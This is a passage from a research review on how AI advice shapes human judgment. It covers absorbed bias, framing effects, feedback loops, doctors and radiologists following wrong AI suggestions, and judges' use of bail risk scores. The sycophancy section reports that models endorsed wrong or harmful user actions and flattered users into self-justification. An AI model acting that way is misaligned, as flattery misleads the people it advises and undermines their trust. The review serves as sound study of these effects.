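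Allan and colleagues report that people adopted more of the AI's bias from stereotyped advice than from counter-stereotyped advice, 46 percent against 29 percent in the second experiment. But they divided people's final bias by the AI's without subtracting the bias people started with. If people began with a stereotyped bias 8 percent as large as the AI's, and either kind of advice shifted them by 38 percent of the AI's bias, this method would give 46 and 30 percent. Better evidence that people resist counter-stereotyped advice is that they followed it less than stereotyped advice when judging men, but not when judging women.

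### Advice that strengthens the user's own view

An AI can also make people more biased by telling them they are right, even if it introduces no error of its own. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this in conflicts between people. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o (2024), on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases. They also endorsed 47 percent of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

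The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model set to approve or disapprove. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. After the live chat, people with the approving model rated themselves 1.03 points (about 25 percent) more in the right than the other group did, and 0.49 points (about 10 percent) less willing to make repairs. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75 percent of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared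 with 50 percent of those who had met with approval.

People were just as susceptible when they believed the reply came from an AI as when they believed it came from a person, although they rated the supposed AI's reply lower. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, by contrast, the AI label at least roughly doubled the rate of switching. The tasks may explain the difference, because people can judge a one-word answer of "sad" or "happy" only by its source, while a written reply contains reasons that they can find convincing whoever wrote them.

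These results are harder to interpret because every participant received either approval or disapproval, and nobody judged a conflict without advice. The difference between the groups could mean that flattery made people self-righteous, that criticism made them humble, or both. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The live chats also had no independent verdict on who was at fault, so participants who felt more in the right were not necessarily mistaken. Each person rated only the conflict they had just discussed, so the ratings measure persuasion about one case, not a lasting habit of self-justification.

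The way users phrase a question can invite a one-sided answer. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics. Some prompts stated a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, and then asked either whether it was justified or whether it was unjustified. Others stated the opposite belief. A model that ignores the user's belief and always takes the same position will agree with the user half the time, so 50 percent means no influence. Agreement ranged from 47.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B (2024) to 56.5 percent for Qwen2.5 72B (2024). Gemini 3 Pro (2025) agreed with the user 50.3 percent of the time when its refusals to choose a side were counted as disagreement, and 54 percent when they were excluded.

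Influence was much greater when the prompt asked the model to focus on evidence for or against the user's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) then gave the answer the instruction pointed to in 59 percent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 84 percent. This happened even with questions of fact. When asked to challenge the belief that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, a model could answer "no" and cite the geometry of curved surfaces. Setting the models to reason harder made no real difference.

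A user who asks for supporting evidence and gets it has little to complain about, unless the model also gives a false verdict. The risk is that people forget they asked for only one side. Adas and colleagues had no human participants, so they didn't test whether this happens.

Their small effect of a stated belief is compatible with the frequent endorsements that Cheng and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user but contradicts the user's stated belief, so a test of agreement with stated beliefs would not detect the flattery.

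### Does a feedback loop follow?

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones as they pass between people and AI. For this to happen across a society, the errors people learn from one AI must enter the training data of the next, and that AI must amplify them again. The researchers showed errors passing from people to a classifier and then to new people, but they did not train a second classifier on the new people's answers.

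Simple arithmetic shows what a second circuit would depend on. Let a be the number of times by which training multiplies the bias in the data, and c the share of the AI's bias that people take on. Then, roughly,

people's next bias = a × c × people's current bias

and the bias grows only if a × c is greater than 1. In the face experiment, a was about 5 (from 3.1 points to 15.3) and c was about 0.75 (from 15.3 to 11.4 in the last block). The product is 3.7, so a second circuit would raise the bias from 11 points to about 42, close to the maximum of 50. But people took on only about 8 percent of the bias in the main dot experiment. Combined with the same a, that gives 0.4, and the bias would shrink each time. If the labels are nearly accurate, a is about 1, and the bias shrinks whenever people adopt less than all of it. A loop is therefore most plausible where human judgments are noisy and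 the AI's influence on them is strong. It is much less plausible where someone checks the labels against the facts.

This calculation assumes that all the new training data comes from people the AI has influenced. Most real data would come from a mixture of people, some of whom have never used the system, and many would learn from events that it was wrong. However, wide use of the model would strengthen the bias, because errors that millions of people learn from it are all in the same direction and don't partly cancel out as people's separate errors do in a large collection of judgments.

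Most of these experiments used simulated AIs, which let the researchers control the error exactly and show that people can learn a consistent one. The experiments can't show how often people learn errors from real products, whose mistakes may be less regular and so harder to learn, or more subtle and so harder to notice.

Sycophancy could sustain a different loop, through people's preferences instead of their errors. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to return to the approving model. If developers train models on such ratings, the models will become more flattering. The sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that this can happen, though OpenAI's quick withdrawal of it shows that a developer can interrupt the loop when its effects are obvious. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in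 *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, propose a longer loop, in which vulnerable users seek out an agreeable chatbot, use it more and become more isolated. They cite a four-week trial with 981 people in which those who chose to spend more time with a chatbot were lonelier, but they note that this doesn't establish cause and call for independent long-term studies.

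At least one report describes learning outside the laboratory. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used. A case study can't rule out other causes, but this one suggests that experienced professionals learn from these systems too.

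## Trials with doctors and other professionals

Trials with professionals test whether expertise helps people notice when an AI is wrong. It should help, because a radiologist knows far more about mammograms than a laboratory volunteer knows about film costumes. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

### Experienced doctors and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

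| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Radiologists with different levels of experience read mammograms about equally accurately when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still got fewer than half of the mammograms right.

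The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm. As Diagnostic Imaging points out, the researchers did not test how radiologists performed without the AI. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway.

An AI can also mislead a doctor by failing to flag something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median cancer detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at these cases less, which is more direct evidence of reduced scrutiny than Shaw and Nave had from their puzzles.

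Training in how to use AI might help where medical experience doesn't. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o (2024). For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

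Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed recommendations on three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for the diagnosis they ranked first. Because these averages cover all six cases, the loss in diagnostic reasoning on the three flawed ones was about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, so the loss among those who saw an error was probably larger.

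In the trial, the course was not enough to prevent serious harm from wrong advice. All the physicians had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it made them more careful.

### Errors made by working systems

Planted errors may differ from the ones a real system makes, so Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working program that made real errors. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The estimate matters because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants judged 20 images without the program and, two weeks later, judged the same images with its estimates shown. The researchers had trained the program on only one of the study's three image collections. It was highly accurate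 on about half the images but made substantial errors on the rest.

With the program, participants' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they had ten seconds per image. But in 67 of 560 judgments, participants switched to the program's side of the 25 percent threshold, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38 new ones.

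The 38 new errors give the paper's automation bias rate of 7 percent. On this measure, the advice did slightly more harm than good, although it brought estimates closer to the truth on average. This can happen because a more accurate estimate can still fall on the wrong side of the decision threshold. If the true figure is 30 percent, moving from 45 to 22 reduces the error from 15 points to 8 but leads to the wrong decision about the test. Some of the 38 errors might have occurred without the program, because people seldom repeat an estimate exactly after two weeks and no group did the task twice without help.

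In a statistical model of the final estimates, participants' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the program's estimates had 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but the program's estimates were relevant evidence, and giving them almost equal weight could be sensible if the program was about as accurate as the participants. Participants still moved towards the program's estimates when these were poor, though by less, and this is a clearer problem.

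Time pressure increased reliance on the program from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were 19 new errors both with and without the time limit, but they were larger with it, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4. More experienced participants relied on the program less, with a difference of about 0.18 between those with under five years of experience and those with over 15.

Less experienced doctors may be easier to mislead, but they also have more to gain from AI recommendations. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five real admission records each from patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw a list of ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 (2024), and answered again. Recently trained physicians and specialists in other fields improved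 significantly, but haematologists, who had done well from the start, did not.

When o1's list did not include the correct diagnosis, physicians rarely improved their answers and sometimes did worse, even after reading the model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues report that the odds of failing to improve were about 46 times higher in these cases. This figure counts unchanged answers together with worse ones. Since a list without the correct diagnosis was unlikely to improve an answer, the figure is a poor measure of how often the model misled physicians.

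### Good advice that doctors do not use

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of them could use their usual references and internet searches, and half could also use GPT-4 (2023). Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

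The physicians may have rejected good advice, but GPT-4 may also have given them worse advice than it produced when it scored 92 percent alone. The physicians wrote their own questions, while the researchers tested the model with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The model's score also comes from only three runs through the six cases.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the problem of differing questions by showing an AI's predictions directly to 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78 percent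 of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. They became more accurate when those predictions were confident and less accurate when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own ("automation neglect") and treating the two as independent, even though both come from the same X-ray.

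Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. The radiologist should put the chance at 4/13, or 31 percent. If the AI raises its estimate solely because of the same shadow, it adds no new evidence. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will multiply the odds by 16 and put the chance at 16/25, or 64 percent.

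Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight still benefits from seeing its prediction, though less than they could. Double counting can leave the radiologist worse off than with no AI at all, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not solve the whole problem. The researchers calculate that, unless training can correct both errors, it is usually best to let either the radiologist or the AI decide a case alone, rather than have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

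How much doctors use advice also depends on the task. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four diagnostic studies (*Under what influence*, 2026). The AI had the most influence on decisions about X-rays. With MRI scans, the odds that clinicians wrongly kept their own answer were about seven times the odds that they correctly switched to the AI's.

### Trials in which AI helped

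Newer trials with language models have found larger benefits. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, on complex kidney cases. One group worked alone. The other gave a diagnosis, saw suggestions from GPT-5 (2025), and could then revise their answer. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5 percent of cases with GPT-5, compared with 37.2 percent without it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1 percent.

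Doctors in the GPT-5 group gave 178 wrong first answers where the model was right. They corrected 85 and kept 93, so under-reliance was still common. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. However, the 69 appear to be all the group's correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone.

Before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, doctors in the GPT-5 group were right only 25.4 percent of the time, well below the 37.2 percent accuracy of doctors who worked alone, although the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random. They may have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. If so, the availability of AI changed their reasoning before they saw any advice, and the count of spoiled answers does not include this effect. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a better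 measure of the benefit than the 32-point improvement within the GPT-5 group.

Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a second trial by Qazi's team, in which physicians who had taken an AI course scored 71.4 percent with a language model and 42.6 percent without one. The physicians who scored 73.3 percent when half the recommendations they received contained errors may therefore still have done better than they would have with no AI. But the cases in the two trials may have differed in difficulty, and nobody has directly compared flawed recommendations with no AI.

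*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and updates its suggestions as the conversation goes on. In spring 2025, 13 family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, raised the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. Consultations took about 11 percent longer. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

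The assistant also ran in the background of consultations where doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could measure how often doctors would have made the same mistake anyway. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8 percent of doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis, as did 38.8 percent of those who couldn't. The assistant may therefore have caused fewer than a third of the matching errors, though a study without this comparison might have attributed all of them to it. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 37 points.

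The assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 43.9 points. In the easiest quarter, it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers ranked cases by how often unassisted doctors got them right. If those doctors happened to do badly on a case, it would count as hard and the assistant would seem to have helped more than it did.

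The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). It also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

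Screening with AI had a sensitivity of 80.5 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening. Sensitivity here means:

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + cancers that appeared before the next screening)

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and 5.0 without it. Another 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared later with AI, compared with 1.76 without it. The false-alarm rate was about the same, and radiologists using AI did 44 percent fewer readings.

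Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 1.4 additional cancers found per 1,000 women, because the number of cancers that appeared later fell only slightly, perhaps by chance. Some of the additional cancers would have become dangerous, so finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many were of each kind. Because it compared two whole procedures, it is good evidence about how to organise screening but not about how individual radiologists responded when the AI was wrong.

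Sánchez concludes that AI helps with bounded detection tasks, such as finding a tumour in an image, but not with open-ended diagnosis. The first claim has good support. For example, in a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8 percent of patients when a program flagged suspicious growths, compared with 40.4 percent without it. The second claim is based on Goh and colleagues' trial, which Sánchez calls the only randomised one of its kind, but the kidney and family-medicine trials are evidence against this claim.

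### Why the results differ

Doctors who know more have less to gain from advice and more to lose. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in a share h of cases and the AI is right in a share a, with independent errors. Let u be the chance that the doctor adopts correct advice after a wrong first answer, and v the chance that the doctor adopts wrong advice after a correct one. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − h) × a × u − h × (1 − a) × v

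If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, a doctor who is right 40 percent of the time has a chance to correct an error in 48 percent of cases and risks abandoning a correct answer in only 8 percent. This doctor benefits even if wrong advice is several times as persuasive as correct advice. For a doctor who is right 90 percent of the time, those figures are 8 and 18 percent, so this doctor must be more than twice as likely to adopt correct advice as wrong advice to avoid becoming less accurate overall. Expertise can therefore protect doctors against individual errors, as it partly did for the most experienced radiologists, without ensuring that advice improves their decisions. The same arithmetic would explain why Yu's haematologists gained so little and why the Madrid doctors did worse on easy cases.

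Planted errors make the balance of benefit and harm worse, probably because they fall in different cases from a real system's errors. Researchers can plant an error in a case that most doctors would get right, while a real system's errors are more likely to come in cases that doctors also find hard. The error rate is not the main reason, since 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, while the assistant in Madrid gave a wrong main suggestion in 98 of 260 consultations (38 percent). Many doctors in Madrid reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without seeing its suggestion. Language models' human-like biases in medical reasoning could increase this overlap. When the AI and the doctor would make the same mistake, wrong advice turns fewer correct answers into wrong ones, but the doctor is also less likely to notice that the advice is wrong.

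Goh's control group could search the internet and medical references, but the unassisted doctors in the kidney and Madrid trials could not. Some of the benefit in those two trials might disappear if the unassisted doctors could look things up. GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than GPT-4, so it isn't possible to tell from these trials how much of the improvement came from better advice and how much from comparing against doctors without references.

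The timing of advice may matter as well. The kidney specialists and haematologists gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, while Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggestion as they read the images. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* reports that people rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Seeing the recommendation first could make them easier to mislead, but a doctor who has already committed to an answer may find it harder to change.

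In their survey, Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the disagreement about automation bias to a poor fit between people and tasks. Experts doing their own kind of work showed weak automation bias or none in seven studies. Two other studies found automation bias in people who had relevant training but were given unfamiliar tasks, such as medical students labelling medical articles by topic. Someone who knows medicine but has never done the task may have little basis for overruling an AI.

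Fit can't be the whole explanation, because reading mammograms and diagnosing patients are ordinary work for the doctors whom Dratsch and Qazi misled. Even on a familiar task, a program's advice can be hard to check. During a colonoscopy, a doctor can look at a growth the program flags and judge it, but can find one the program missed only by searching as carefully as they would without it.

Stakes also differ, but their effect is hard to isolate. Nobody's health depended on the written cases, and the doctors in the kidney and Madrid trials were unpaid volunteers. Responsibility for a real patient might make a doctor check more carefully, while fatigue and a long queue might make them check less carefully. Researchers can't ethically plant errors in the care of real patients, so the most precise measurements of how doctors respond to wrong advice come from simulations.

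## Records from courts, hospitals and online recommenders

Courts, hospitals and online shops keep records of decisions that people made with an AI's help, sometimes over many years. These decisions had real consequences, and the people making them had time to form habits and could ignore the AI. Simulated cases capture little of this. But records usually lack a known right answer, unlike laboratory puzzles. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers can therefore use records to find mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions. This is called the selective labels problem.

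Records also don't show what the same person would have decided without the AI. Comparing a court's decisions before and after it adopts risk scores doesn't isolate the scores' effect, because new laws, new judges or a change in crime could also alter those decisions. The best studies compare similar cases that received different advice, either by historical accident or because researchers assigned it at random.

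### Bail in Kentucky

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that most of these scores come from older statistical formulas instead of machine learning.

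Kentucky's formula in 2011 added up points for facts such as a pending case (seven points) or an earlier misdemeanour conviction (two). Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and judges saw only the category. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not demand money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Just before the law, judges had released only 32 percent of these defendants without money bail, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

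Because judges already had the scores, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could measure what the recommendation added:

effect = (change for low- and moderate-risk defendants) − (change for high-risk defendants)

Albright used high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as a comparison group, so anything that affected all bail decisions equally cancels out. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off between 13 and 14 points, who differ little apart from their risk category. Judges already saw the first group labelled "moderate" and the second "high" before the law, so Albright measured how much the gap between the groups grew afterwards.

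Decisions without money bail became about 50 percent more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants, and about 40 percent more common near the cut-off. The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which they seem to have used in only about 80 percent of cases before. After accounting for that change, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 percent increase in such decisions near the cut-off to the recommendation itself.

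Albright argues that a recommendation reduces blame. The public sees the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge detains someone unnecessarily. Under the new law, the judge could share the blame with the legislature. Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, for whom the category gave the judge no new information. Judges might also have felt a duty to respect the legislature's wishes, which would produce the same pattern. But *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) gives another reason to suspect that blame influences judges. Judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before a competitive election, and returned to normal soon after it. The rate of misconduct before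 trial hardly changed.

Kentucky's judges still often ignored the recommendation. The share of these defendants who avoided money bail rose by 50 percent from a base of 32 percent, so about half still faced it. Release rose by 4 percentage points, instead of the 37 that full compliance would have brought, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). The effect on release was perhaps smaller because some defendants pay their bail and are released either way. The Intercept (2020) reports that the effect had faded by 2016, and that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

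### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to divert low-risk nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders on either side of the cut-off for diversion. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The scores influenced judges, but judges diverted fewer than half of those the tool recommended for diversion.

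A comparison at the cut-off can show that advice changed decisions, but not whether it improved them. To test for improvement, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Reoffending should have fallen if the scores had helped judges identify dangerous people, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

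Age explains part of this. Young defendants get high scores because they reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and it would have risen by 15 if judges had fully complied with the scores. A judge who overrides a 19-year-old's high score may accept the prediction but still think prison is wrong, so the override is under-reliance only if the judge's sole aim is to prevent crime.

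The scores for sex offenders lowered sentences overall, even though the policy allowed judges to lengthen sentences for high-risk offenders and offered no reduction for the others. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political attack if they were lenient and the person reoffended. Albright's explanation for Kentucky is similar.

### Whether overrides help

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there gives judges one aim, to release most defendants while minimising misconduct before trial, so overrides of the algorithm's recommendations are easier to evaluate than in Virginia. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*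 (2024).

To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers had to estimate how often defendants would have misbehaved if the algorithm had decided alone. Judges had jailed some of the people it would have released, so no one could observe how those people would have behaved. The researchers compared stricter and more lenient judges, which was a fair comparison because the court assigned cases almost at random. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct from 10 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent see it from 11 percent. Extending the line gives an estimate of 12 percent if judges released everyone in the group. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a lenient judge would otherwise look unskilled just for releasing more people.

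About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of facts it didn't have, such as a defendant's mental health. The weaker judges gave too much weight to uninformative facts, such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

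The results depend on extending the line correctly, though they were similar when the researchers extended it in several different ways. The study included only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people. Because the judges saw a score in every case, the study evaluates their overrides but not whether seeing scores helped them.

### A lottery in Wisconsin

Only a trial that withholds the score from some cases can answer that. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores nine factors and recommends either cash bail or release without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in each group.

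| Recommendation and decision | Judge without the assessment | Judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge set cash bail | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge released | 20.7 | 17.1 |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 9.4 | 7.4 |

The judge's decisions matched the assessment's recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5 percent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have occurred anyway.

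Random assignment also gets round the missing outcomes. The judge's error rate is

P(released, misbehaved) + P(cash bail, would have behaved)

Nobody can observe the second part directly, but it equals

P(would have behaved) − P(released, behaved)

A lottery formed the two groups, so the share of defendants who would have behaved if released is the same in both, apart from chance. That share cancels when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. The remaining terms depend only on released defendants, whose behaviour is on record.

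The assessment did not significantly change the judge's error rate, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Kosuke Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had suggested that the assessment might spare women from unnecessarily harsh decisions while making the judge stricter with high-risk men. The later analysis found no significant improvement for either sex.

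Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the assessment would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone. This seems to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, but there Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. The Wisconsin assessment was stricter than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see the assessment, it recommended cash bail about 36 percent of the time, while the judge set cash bail 25 percent of the time. Only 5 to 25 percent of defendants misbehaved, depending on the outcome counted, so a stricter assessment would tend to make more errors even if it ranked defendants by risk just as well as the judge.

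Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. The Wisconsin trial supports the first conclusion, but the second is harder to establish because a judge who often overrides recommendations may still accept the wrong ones. In the mid-Atlantic city, at least, most judges would have reduced misconduct by overriding recommendations less often.

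### Miscalculated scores in child welfare

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how people respond when a real system gives them a wrong score. From August 2016, staff on the county's child welfare hotline saw a score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a call. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating. For a time, the fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into the formula, so the displayed score sometimes differed from the correct one, usually slightly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones.

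Staff responded to the tool without following it blindly. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent for calls whose correct score would have required approval to dismiss. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underscored calls that staff had chosen to investigate, and for 15 percent of the others. Staff therefore seem to have identified families who needed help, not just families with a high recalculated score.

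Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all calls that the system flagged as needing approval to dismiss, and 57 percent of those it had flagged by mistake. At lower displayed scores, they treated overestimates much like correct scores.

These workers could resist an error without recognising it, because they heard the call and could look up the family's records, including facts that the fault had turned into zeros. They may simply have acted on the evidence the formula should have used. People solving puzzles with a secretly faulty chatbot had no such records. But access to evidence isn't always enough, since the radiologists misled by wrong ratings had the mammograms in front of them. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the hotline staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. Workers who have always had a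 score might not do as well.

### Colonoscopy after AI becomes routine

Laboratory sessions are too short to show how years of AI assistance affect a skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to look for such an effect, comparing colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres began using it. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth. The rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network.

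A change in patients' age or sex doesn't explain the fall. Based on the raw figures, the odds of finding a growth after AI was introduced were 0.73 times the odds before, and adjusting for age and sex gave 0.69. But the comparison had no group of doctors who never used AI, so something else, such as a busier schedule, could have lowered detection over the same period. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may also have differed from earlier patients in ways other than age and sex.

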